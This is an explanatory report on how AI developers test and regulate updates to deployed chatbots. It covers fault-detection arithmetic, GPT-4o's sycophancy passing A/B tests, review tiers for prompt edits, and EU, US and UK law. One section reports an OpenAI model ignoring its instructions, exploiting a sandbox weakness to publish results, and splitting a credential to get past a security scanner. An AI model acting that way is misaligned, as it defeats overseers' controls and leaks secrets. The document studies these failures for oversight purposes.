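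### The chance of finding a rare fault

An illustrative calculation shows why tests before release and a canary release do different jobs. Suppose the two lines make one reply in 10,000 harmful, so $p = 0.0001$. Assume that the test conversations resemble real ones, that each reply has the same independent chance of being harmful, and that whoever checks the replies recognises every harmful one. The chance that $n$ test replies include at least one harmful reply is

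$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

A company that tested $n = 1{,}000$ replies would have about a 10% chance of catching the fault before release. To raise that chance to 95%, it would need to test about 30,000. An automated test could check that many, but it is far too many for staff to read by hand.

Now suppose the edit goes live on a service that produces 10 million replies a day. The expected number of harmful replies is the number of replies multiplied by $p$:

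- Full release for 16 hours, as long as Grok's faulty code was live in July 2025, gives $10{,}000{,}000 \times \tfrac{16}{24} \times 0.0001 \approx 667$.
- A canary release to 1% of traffic for a whole day gives $100{,}000 \times 0.0001 = 10$.

The canary is almost certain to contain at least one harmful reply, while causing about a seventieth of the harm. But ten people still get a harmful answer. That may be tolerable if the answer is bad restaurant advice, but not if it is working instructions on a pathogen. For severe risks, the company has to find the fault before it releases the edit to anyone outside.

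If the monitor wrongly flags one harmless reply in 1,000, one day of canary release produces about 100 false alarms, and that number varies by about 10 by chance. The ten real cases would therefore be hard to distinguish from normal variation. Nine days would give about 90 real cases against a chance variation of about 30, which is a fairly clear signal. Alternatively, staff could read all 110 replies flagged on the first day in an afternoon, if the company's privacy rules let them. Similar noise may partly explain why Anthropic took weeks to separate complaints about its server faults from normal variation in feedback.

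The assumption of independence is the weakest, because chatbot faults tend to cluster. Suppose the 1,000 test replies come from only 50 questions, each asked 20 times, and a given question either always triggers the fault or never does. The test is then equivalent to only 50 independent replies, and the chance of finding the fault falls from 10% to about 0.5%. Clustering can also cause a canary to miss a fault. If the 1,000 harmful replies that a full day would produce all go to 100 users, ten each, a canary given to a random 1% of users has a 37% chance of including none of those 100. Canaries would still produce ten harmful replies on average, but many would produce none and the rest would produce ten or more.

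A tester needs far fewer questions if the harmful replies are concentrated in one subject and the tester knows which one. If only 1% of conversations are about risky personal plans, and the two lines do harm only there, in one reply in 100, then 300 varied test questions about risky plans would have a 95% chance of finding the fault. A random test would need 100 times as many questions for the same chance. A reviewer who had read the two lines could easily guess the subject.

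The best published tests can find faults rarer than the one in this example. Williams and colleagues calculated that their check of live traffic should reveal any new kind of misbehaviour that occurs in about 3 replies per 100,000, if their automated search notices anything that appears at least ten times in the sample. OpenAI puts the limit of its simulations at about 1 in 200,000 messages. At 10 million replies a day, a fault slightly rarer than that could go undetected and still produce nearly 50 harmful replies daily. The researchers also left out business customers' traffic and conversations with attached files, so they would miss any fault specific to those.

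### Why GPT-4o passed its A/B test

In the GPT-4o update of April 2025, the A/B test failed to catch HH's flattery because it measured approval, and flattery increases approval. The flattery was not rare, so this arithmetic does not explain the failure.

The invented scores from the earlier example make this plain. Users gave an honest answer 0.4 and a flattering one 0.9. If a share $f$ of the answers are flattering, the average user score is

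$$0.9f + 0.4(1-f) = 0.4 + 0.5f,$$

which rises with $f$. An update that increased the share of flattering answers from 10% to 30% would raise the average from 0.45 to 0.55, and the company would see a clear improvement. Adding more users to the test would only make it more confident in the wrong conclusion.

OpenAI measured users' ratings, preferences and habits, all of which had this weakness to some degree. Because the ratings were also part of the reward in HH's training, the test partly measured whether training had achieved its aim. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the rate at which users returned daily or weekly had by then become an important yardstick at OpenAI, and flattery may well raise that rate.

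The A/B test was also used to choose between versions. Engineers had narrowed the candidates to a handful with the best scores for intelligence and safety, and HH stood out when users tried them. If the candidates differed in how much they flattered users, choosing the most popular one would tend to favor the most sycophantic, so the test may have made the failure more likely.

OpenAI could have used the same trial to have graders check whether each answer contradicted the user when the user was wrong, without telling them which version had produced it. This would have added a day or so. OpenAI later said that its A/B tests had lacked the right signals. It was still under commercial pressure in October 2025, when Nick Turley sent staff a message about competition and linked to a memo that included the goal of raising daily active users by 5% before the end of the year.

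### Matching the checks to the known failures

The table looks more certain than it is because it relies on hindsight. A reviewer at the time would not have known which fault to expect. The times are estimates for running checks the company has already built.

| Failure | Check most likely to catch it | Time for that check | Check that missed it or probably would have |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok, February 2025: line protecting Musk and Trump | Approval by a second person | Minutes | Tests of general ability |
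| Grok, May 2025: edit on South Africa | Software that refuses unapproved edits | Minutes | A review process that staff can bypass |
| GPT-4o, April 2025: flattery | Sycophancy tests, and hands-on testers with the authority to stop a release | Hours to two days | A/B test of approval |
| Grok, July 2025: old instructions restored by code | Comparison of the complete instructions | Minutes | Review of the prompt files alone |
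| Grok 4, July 2025: searches for Musk's views | Hands-on use with questions about opinions | A day | Reading the prompt, which didn't mention Musk's views |
| Claude, August–September 2025: server faults | Constant quality tests on each group of live servers | Continuous | Any check of the prompt or weights |
| Claude Code, March 2026: less reasoning by default | Gradual release, with attention to complaints | Days | Internal tests, which showed the loss but not how much customers would mind |
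| Claude Code, March 2026: lost reasoning | Tests of long sessions resumed after a break | Hours | Code review and staff use |
| Claude Code, April 2026: length limit | Broader regression tests, with lines removed one at a time | Hours to a day | Weeks of narrower tests |

No single check catches more than a few of these failures, but the quickest ones work well against Grok's three worst episodes. An enforced approval and a comparison of the complete instructions might together take half an hour per change, though neither would help if the approver wanted the harmful result.

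A rule that only set a minimum number of days would not have caught the length limit, which passed weeks of testing because the tests were too narrow.

### How long developers test and how often they update

Published evidence on testing time mostly concerns new models. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had recently given staff and outside groups just days to assess its models. Testers had days for the o3 model, compared with six months for GPT-4, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. The Financial Times based its report on eight people familiar with the matter, according to Investing.com's *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). Some of them said the tests had become less thorough and had too few resources.

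OpenAI's Johannes Heidecke replied that automation had helped the company strike "a good balance", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. He has a point, since a program can run in hours tests that once took a team weeks. The comparison with GPT-4 also somewhat exaggerates the cut in testing time, because GPT-4 was a bigger step into the unknown than later models built on similar methods. But automated tests are weakest against faults that nobody has described yet, as HH showed two weeks after the Financial Times report.

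Developers update live products far more often than they release new models. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in a year, or about one every ten weeks, which leaves time for almost any review. Programming tools change much faster. Anthropic fixed Claude Code's lost reasoning in version 2.1.101, on 10 April 2026, and withdrew the length limit in version 2.1.116, ten days later. That is more than one release a day, unless it skipped some numbers. At this pace, Anthropic can keep its promise to run broad tests on every prompt edit only if it automates most of the work or groups several edits into one release. Grouping saves time, but when a test fails, the company would still have to remove lines one at a time to find the edit that caused the problem.

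Weekly rates of misbehaviour give an indirect measure of how much a chatbot changes between launches. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI found that, for the typical category of misbehaviour, the rate varied more while one model was in service than between that model and its successor. The reverse was true for the categories with the largest variation. The researchers warn that system-prompt updates, other adjustments and shifts in what people ask about confound the comparison, so it isn't evidence that prompt edits caused the variation. It does suggest that a launch-day test result can be out of date within months, and that the company's own researchers could not easily separate the effect of a prompt edit from everything else.

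### Faults that OpenAI found in limited use

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) gives one detailed account of limited release working as its advocates hope. OpenAI allowed limited, monitored internal use of a general-purpose model that can work alone for very long periods. During that use, the model showed behavior that pre-deployment tests had missed.

In one case, staff told the model to post its results from a public benchmark only on Slack. The model instead followed the benchmark's instructions, which were to submit results on GitHub. Earlier models had given up when the sandbox, the closed environment meant to keep them off the internet, stood in the way. This one spent an hour finding a weakness in it and then published its work. In another case, a scanner blocked the model because its code contained an access credential. The model split the credential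 into two disguised pieces, which the code rejoined when it ran, and explained that it was doing this to get past the scanner.

OpenAI paused access to the model. It turned the failures into new tests, trained the model to remember instructions over long tasks, and added a monitor that follows the whole sequence of actions, because each action could look acceptable on its own. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low severity. OpenAI says that by 20 July 2026, limited access had been back for several weeks without a serious incident of this kind.

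OpenAI concludes that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour, so a company also needs to monitor the system in use and be able to pause it or return to an earlier version. OpenAI's account supports this, although it gives no figures for how many people had access, how long the pause lasted or how many faults the monitor missed. The limited release still did some harm, because although OpenAI quickly closed the GitHub submission, other participants had already seen the method and used it in their own entries. Even a small trial of an agent that can act on the outside world needs firm limits on what the agent can reach.

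The case involved a new model rather than an edited prompt, but its lesson probably applies to agents' prompts too. A line such as "keep trying until the task is done" might encourage some of the same persistence, which a test made of short tasks would not show.

### Minutes, days and the emergency route

If a company put every edit through every step, correcting a product name would take days. Medical-device regulation offers a precedent for sorting changes in advance. In the United States, a manufacturer can submit a "predetermined change control plan" to the Food and Drug Administration along with its device. The plan describes the changes the manufacturer intends to make, how it will test them and what risks they carry. Once the agency authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application each time, though other significant changes may need one.

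A chatbot developer could write a similar plan for its live updates. The suggested plan below uses the steps above, with times for a company that has automated what it can.

| Type of edit | Example | Checks before full release | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts and layout | A new product name; the format of dates | Record, second approval, comparison of complete instructions, short regression test | Under an hour |
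| Tone and behaviour | The two lines about users' plans; a length limit | The same, plus broad regression tests, replay of real conversations, hands-on use and a canary release | Two to five days |
| Safeguards, tools and permissions | Deleting an instruction about pathogens; letting the model send email | The same, plus adversarial testing and approval from the staff responsible for severe risks, all before any canary release | One week or more |

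Sorting changes into groups is the weak point, because the engineer who writes an edit will tend to put it in the quickest group. The second reviewer should therefore choose the group, based on the complete instructions rather than the engineer's description. A code update that was supposed to leave the instructions unchanged would move up a group if the comparison showed new text. The slower group is safer in doubtful cases, and the delay would matter little for ordinary edits. Most of the changes OpenAI listed for ChatGPT between May 2025 and May 2026 could have waited three days without anyone minding. New weights would need at least the checks in the last row and tests of dangerous capabilities.

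Emergency fixes need a separate route. Two people, one of whom did not write the fix, read the complete instructions, run a short fixed set of tests, and approve the fix within minutes. It then goes to everyone at once. Where possible, the fix should restore a version that worked or turn the feature off, since the company already knows how the system behaves in either case. New wording is riskier, as xAI found with its fix to Grok 4's prompt.

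The full review starts as soon as the fix is live, and the fix should expire after a set period, perhaps a week, unless it passes the review. Otherwise a line written in a hurry can stay in the prompt for months because nobody remembers why it is there. Edits that loosen a safeguard should not use this route. If a filter blocks too many harmless biology questions, users are annoyed, but loosening it can wait until the adversarial tests are done.

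## What the law requires when a deployed model is changed

The review times suggested in the last section are not legally binding, but several laws require companies to assess or report certain changes to a product already in use. California's Senate Bill 53 and the European Union's AI Act apply to models and mainly concern large-scale harm. The EU's Digital Services Act and the UK's Online Safety Act apply to online services and concern illegal content and other harm to users. A prompt edit clearly changes the service, so the laws on services may apply to it more directly than the laws on models.

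### The EU code's rules on updates

The AI Act requires companies that provide general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to assess and reduce that risk. The voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) explains how in its chapter on safety and security. A company can rely on the code to show that it complies with the Act, although following the code isn't conclusive proof. xAI signed the safety and security chapter but not the ones on transparency and copyright, according to the European Commission (2025).

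Signatories promise two kinds of assessment. Throughout a model's life, they run lighter evaluations, such as automated tests, at trigger points that they choose and justify in their own frameworks. The code suggests defining these points by time, computing power, stage of development, user access or affordances (roughly, what the model can reach and do, for example through its tools). Before a model goes on the market, and again after certain changes, they must also do a full assessment, identifying each systemic risk, analysing it and deciding whether it is acceptable.

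The code requires the lighter evaluations. xAI wrote in its framework only that it "may" run them at its trigger points, which is a weaker commitment than the one it signed.

Before release, the company also gives a Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The report must include the system prompt, which most developers keep from the public. But the AI Office gets the version in use when the company wrote the report.

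Under the code, as in OpenAI's framework, a company must update its report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that its justification for accepting the systemic risks "has been materially undermined". A new prompt does not by itself require an update. The code's examples of possible triggers include those OpenAI gives, such as further post-training, as well as near misses and access to more tools.

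If the company deliberately changes a model and puts the change on the market, it must finish both the full assessment and the updated report before release. Otherwise, it has a "reasonable amount of time" after it learns of the problem. The company then normally gives the AI Office the updated report within five business days of approving it internally.

### How the code would class a prompt edit

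The table applies these rules to the invented prompt edits and to some of the real failures. The answers are interpretations, and no regulator or court appears to have ruled on any of them.

| Live update | Does it undermine the justification? | When the full assessment is due |
|---|---|---|
| Two lines telling a chatbot to support users' plans | Probably not, unless the company treats harm to public mental health as a systemic risk | Probably never for this edit alone |
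| Deleting an instruction to decline questions about pathogens | Yes, if the justification relied on the instruction | Before release, if the prompt counts as part of the model |
| Letting the model send email | Possibly; the code gives new tools as an example | Before release, if it does |
| Retraining that makes a chatbot flatter its users, as with GPT-4o in April 2025 | Uncertain; the code gives post-training as an example, but flattery may not be a systemic risk | Before release, if it does |
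| Code that accidentally restores old instructions, as with Grok in July 2025 | Uncertain, because hateful posts may not be a systemic risk either | Within a reasonable time after the company finds out, if it does |

The answer for the pathogen instruction depends on what "model" means. The code defines the system prompt as something a company provides "to a model", which suggests that the prompt is separate from the model. The chapter also applies only to models, not to the AI systems built on them. On this reading, deleting the instruction changes the system rather than the model, so the company could update its report afterwards.

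But under the code, copies of a model with different safety measures also count as different versions. If the instruction was a safety measure, deleting it creates a new version, and the company has deliberately changed the model. This reading is better because Samwald and colleagues ask signatories to interpret the chapter according to its purpose of reducing systemic risk. A company would defeat that purpose if it removed a safeguard and assessed the result days later.

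It is also unclear which harms count as systemic risks. Every signatory must assess four: mass-casualty weapons, loss of control, large-scale cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also consider other risks, and the code's examples include risks to public mental health, discrimination, hateful content and sexual images made without consent. Sycophancy may not qualify, because a systemic risk has to be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and much weaker chatbots can flatter people too. But under the code, a model's reach can make a risk systemic, and ChatGPT's reach is enormous. A company could consider sycophancy and decide that it is not a systemic risk, and the AI Office could disagree.

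For its most capable models, a company must send an updated report at least every six months. It can skip this if the model's "capabilities, propensities, and/or affordances have not changed". A propensity is a tendency to behave in a certain way, and a prompt edit can change it without changing the model's capabilities. OpenAI's version of this exception mentions only capabilities, so OpenAI could skip an update under its framework when the code arguably requires one.

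### Models "similarly safe or safer"

The company can also skip the six-monthly update if a model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model for every systemic risk it has identified. The reference model must have been on the market before the code appeared in July 2025, or have passed the full assessment. The company must know its design and safeguards well, which the code assumes for the company's own models. The new version then has to meet three conditions for each risk:

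1. The company foresees no materially different way in which the harm could come about.
2. The new version scores no higher than the reference model on relevant short benchmarks, apart from negligible differences or minor gains that don't materially increase the risk.
3. No known difference between the two, including a difference in safeguards, could foreseeably cause a material increase in risk.

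For this comparison, "model" means a single version, so a company could arguably compare a chatbot under its new prompt with the same chatbot under the old one. For weapons and cyberattacks, the two lines about users' plans would almost certainly meet the conditions. Deleting the pathogen instruction might meet the second condition, because it need not change any benchmark score, but it would fail the third, because the company knows it has removed a safeguard.

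If a version passes, the company also doesn't have to give outside evaluators free access or publish a summary of its report. It must still update the report if the justification fails. The appendix therefore lets companies avoid repeating work, and a company that used it to excuse a weakened safeguard would be misreading it.

### Records and incident reports

Two of the code's less prominent duties are quite relevant to the known failures. Signatories must keep an up-to-date description of how the software components around a model feed into each other, and show it to the AI Office on request. That description would include the software that assembles Grok's prompt. If xAI had kept one in July 2025, it might have noticed the old instructions sooner, but the duty does not require a test after each change.

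Signatories must also report serious incidents. A company must submit its first report within 10 days of learning that its model's involvement led to someone's death, or within 15 days for serious harm to health, including mental health. The final report must analyse the root cause, including the inputs to the model and any safeguards that failed.

A single death is enough to trigger this duty, so its threshold is far lower than that of the rules on systemic risk. The duty may matter more than the rules on updates for a fault like GPT-4o's flattery, although it applies only after someone has been hurt. It may also be hard to show that a chatbot's encouragement led to a particular death.

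Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For models on the market before August 2025, providers have until August 2027 to comply.

### California and New York

Senate Bill 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, as ZwillGen notes. A developer that deploys a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model" must publish a transparency report, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). Wilson Sonsini explains that the report is due before or at the same time as the deployment.

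The law applies to models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, and Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count towards the total. Suppose the original training took $0.9 \times 10^{26}$ operations and a later round of post-training takes $0.2 \times 10^{26}$. The total is then

$$0.9 \times 10^{26} + 0.2 \times 10^{26} = 1.1 \times 10^{26},$$

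so the update brings the model under the law for the first time. A prompt edit adds nothing to the total, however much it changes the model's behaviour.

No one has tested whether a prompt edit could produce a "substantially modified version," a phrase that most naturally describes new weights. But the law leaves much of the answer to the companies. Large developers (those with annual revenue above $500 million) must explain in their frameworks how they decide whether a modification is substantial enough to report, so a developer that sets a high threshold will publish few reports.

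New York's RAISE Act has almost the same rules as California's law. The governor signed the amended version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, but it does not take effect until 1 January 2027. It uses California's definition of catastrophic risk, and the report must disclose details such as the model's release date, supported languages and kinds of output, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Neither state requires developers to include the system prompt in the report.

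New York may settle the meaning of "substantially modified" first. IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* describes a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services that can make rules to implement the law. The office could, for instance, decide that removing a safeguard from a deployed model is a substantial modification.

Companies that only deploy or build on someone else's model are not frontier developers, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), so a business that writes a reckless system prompt for a product built on Claude or GPT has no duty under the act. The security practices that large developers must describe protect "unreleased model weights" from unauthorised modification or transfer, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends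 the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, so the critics' worry about insiders who edit live prompts applies to these laws too.

California law may still cover prompt edits indirectly, by holding large developers to their own frameworks. OpenAI would then be legally required to follow its change-management rule. But that rule is in OpenAI's older Preparedness Framework, not in the document it wrote for Senate Bill 53, and nobody has tested whether the state could enforce the older document.

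President Trump's July 2025 executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, requires US federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. It lets vendors disclose any ideological judgments in a model by sharing its system prompt, specifications, evaluations or other documents. The order does not require vendors to share the system prompt specifically or to disclose later edits to it, though an agency could require disclosure of edits in a contract. The order also allows exceptions for national security systems, which could matter for the Pentagon contract that worried House Democrats after Grok's antisemitic posts.

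### Laws on services

Article 34 of the Digital Services Act requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, including X, to assess the systemic risks of their service and its related systems every year. They must also do this before deploying "functionalities that are likely to have a critical impact" on those risks. The risks include illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, elections, public health, children and people's mental well-being. The duty applies without any capability threshold, and the harm need not involve mass deaths.

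The term "functionality" is hard to apply to prompt changes. A button that lets people edit photos is clearly a functionality, but new wording in a prompt usually isn't, even if it changes thousands of answers. One could argue, though, that an instruction that unlocks a new kind of image gives users a new function. The yearly assessment isn't limited to functionalities, but like xAI's, it could easily miss a short-lived edit.

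The UK's Online Safety Act covers a broader range of changes. Katten's *Ofcom’s Investigations into AI Platforms* explains that a regulated service must update its assessment of illegal content before it makes any significant change. The act refers to changes to any aspect of a service's "design or operation", and a chatbot's instructions plausibly affect how a service operates. A prompt edit that made Grok more willing to produce illegal images on X would probably count as a significant change, but a change of tone probably would not.

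Ofcom, the UK regulator, interprets the duty as covering AI features. Its *Tech firms' responses to our call for action to protect children* gives "the launch of new AI tools" as an example of an update that companies must assess before release. Ofcom (2026) also reported in May that platforms had agreed to tell it about such assessments before making significant changes, although the act doesn't require this notice. It has since begun investigating whether a large platform assessed the risks of disappearing messages before introducing them, according to Lewis Silkin's *Ofcom Investigation Puts Pre-launch Risk Assessments In The Spotlight* (2026). A ruling would help show how Ofcom interprets the duty, although a new feature is an easier case than an edited sentence in a system prompt.

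The Online Safety Act does not cover most private conversations with chatbots. In February 2026 Ofcom (2026) explained that the act doesn't apply to a chatbot that lets users interact only with the chatbot itself, does not search several websites or databases, and cannot produce pornography. Much of what a chatbot generates is outside the act even when the chatbot itself is covered. For example, a reply that praises someone's plan to put her savings into a restaurant would fall outside the act's duties on illegal content, whatever the prompt said.

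Neither law would have clearly covered Grok's earlier failures on X. xAI's engineers did not know that their July 2025 code update would bring back the old instructions, so they had no reason to think they were making a significant change or adding a critical function. Grok's remarks about South Africa in May were offensive and misleading, but many were probably legal.

| Law | What counts as a change | Assessment before or after release | Harms that count | Maximum penalty | Main untested point |
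|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, as explained in the code | Anything that materially undermines the case for accepting systemic risk | Before, for a deliberate change to a model; otherwise within a reasonable time | Weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks, manipulation and other systemic risks | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million | Whether the system prompt is part of the "model" |
| California, Senate Bill 53 | A new or "substantially modified" frontier model | Report before or at release | Over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in one incident | $1 million per violation | Whether a change without new weights can be a substantial modification |
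| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | The same | The same | The same | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | The same, unless the new office makes a rule |
| EU Digital Services Act | A function likely to have a critical impact on a very large platform's risks | Before, and every year | Illegal content and harm to rights, elections, health or children | 6% of worldwide turnover | Whether new instructions can be a "functionality" |
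| UK Online Safety Act | A significant change to a regulated service | Before | Illegal content, and content harmful to children | £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue | Whether a prompt edit can be "significant" |

### Grok's sexualised images

The first major test of the two laws on services began around the start of 2026, when people on X found that Grok would turn ordinary photos of real people into sexualised images without their consent. The victims included women, celebrities, politicians and reportedly children, according to Privacy International's *Collateral Damage*. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, reports "at least" 23,000 images showing child sexual abuse. The figure is an estimate from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, so it is less certain than "at least" suggests.

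Vergnolle writes that Grok's guardrails "were removed, or never built", so the scandal followed either a live update that weakened a safeguard or the launch of a feature without one. In both cases, if the change was significant enough, the duties on services required the platform to assess the risk first. There is some evidence that xAI was badly prepared. According to internal documents reported in the press and cited by Vergnolle, Grok's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025.

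Ofcom contacted X on 5 January and gave it until 9 January to explain itself. On 12 January it opened a formal investigation, partly to determine whether X had updated its risk assessment before making significant changes (Ofcom, 2026). By 15 January, X said it had introduced measures to stop the Grok account from creating intimate images of people. An inquiry can therefore change a product long before it leads to a ruling. But these measures may not have been enough. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* cites a Reuters finding that Grok still produced sexualised images when asked, even when users said the people shown had not consented.

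The investigation concerns X, not xAI, which provides Grok's separate app and website. Ofcom said in February that it could not investigate the creation of illegal images on the standalone service, because the act didn't apply to images made in private without a web search. Ofcom's powers over an image could therefore depend on where the user asked for it, even if the same model produced it. Ofcom was still considering whether xAI had broken the rules on age checks for pornography.

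In February and March, Ofcom researchers tested X and Grok using accounts and devices Ofcom managed, according to Digital Policy Alert. On 14 October Ofcom narrowed the case to illegal content and related complaints. It had found that unverified accounts could access some age-restricted pornography, a problem X then fixed, and it made no finding on the duties to protect children. The illegal-content risk assessment remains part of the case, so Ofcom could still rule on whether X should have assessed Grok's changes first. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) showed the case as open in early December, with no provisional notice against X.

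The European Commission opened its own investigation on 26 January, and it was still pending on 3 December. Vergnolle found that X did not mention Grok as a risk in any of its three yearly risk reports under the Digital Services Act. She argues that Grok is either part of X's service or a related system, so X should have included it. X also classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". If the Commission accepts her argument, platforms will find it harder to leave a built-in chatbot out of their assessments. Even then, the Commission might not specify which changes to a chatbot need a separate assessment.

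The Commission may take a long time. According to inSüdthüringen's *Soziale Medien*, it has opened more than a dozen cases under the act and made 20 preliminary findings of a violation, but has fined only three companies. One of them is X, whose €120 million fine did not concern Grok's images. Vergnolle adds that the US government is pressing European regulators to enforce the act less.

Other authorities have examined the matter under different laws. On 3 February the UK's Information Commissioner's Office opened an investigation into whether X and xAI had processed personal data lawfully and built suitable safeguards into Grok. The office does not appear to have announced a result. Le Monde reported in March that French prosecutors suspected Musk of encouraging the controversy to raise X's value.

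Since early December 2026, the EU has also banned AI systems that generate or alter sexually explicit images to show an identifiable person who hasn't consented, according to Axadle's *EU Ban on Sexualized AI Deepfakes Takes Effect*. The ban depends on what the system produces, so it avoids the argument about which updates count. A company could break it by loosening a filter or deleting an instruction, without retraining the model. Such a ban works only for harms that lawmakers can define in advance, though, and nobody has proposed a similar definition of harmful flattery.

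Data protection law produced a faster result in a separate case. In late October 2026, an AI agent called Grok Bot began collecting information about third parties, such as people in a user's holiday photos, to train X's models. Ireland's Data Protection Commission asked X to stop, and X suspended the practice in November, according to The Insider's *Ирландский регулятор заставил компанию Илона Маска перестать обучать ИИ*. The regulator got a live change halted within weeks, without a formal ruling on whether the change was lawful.
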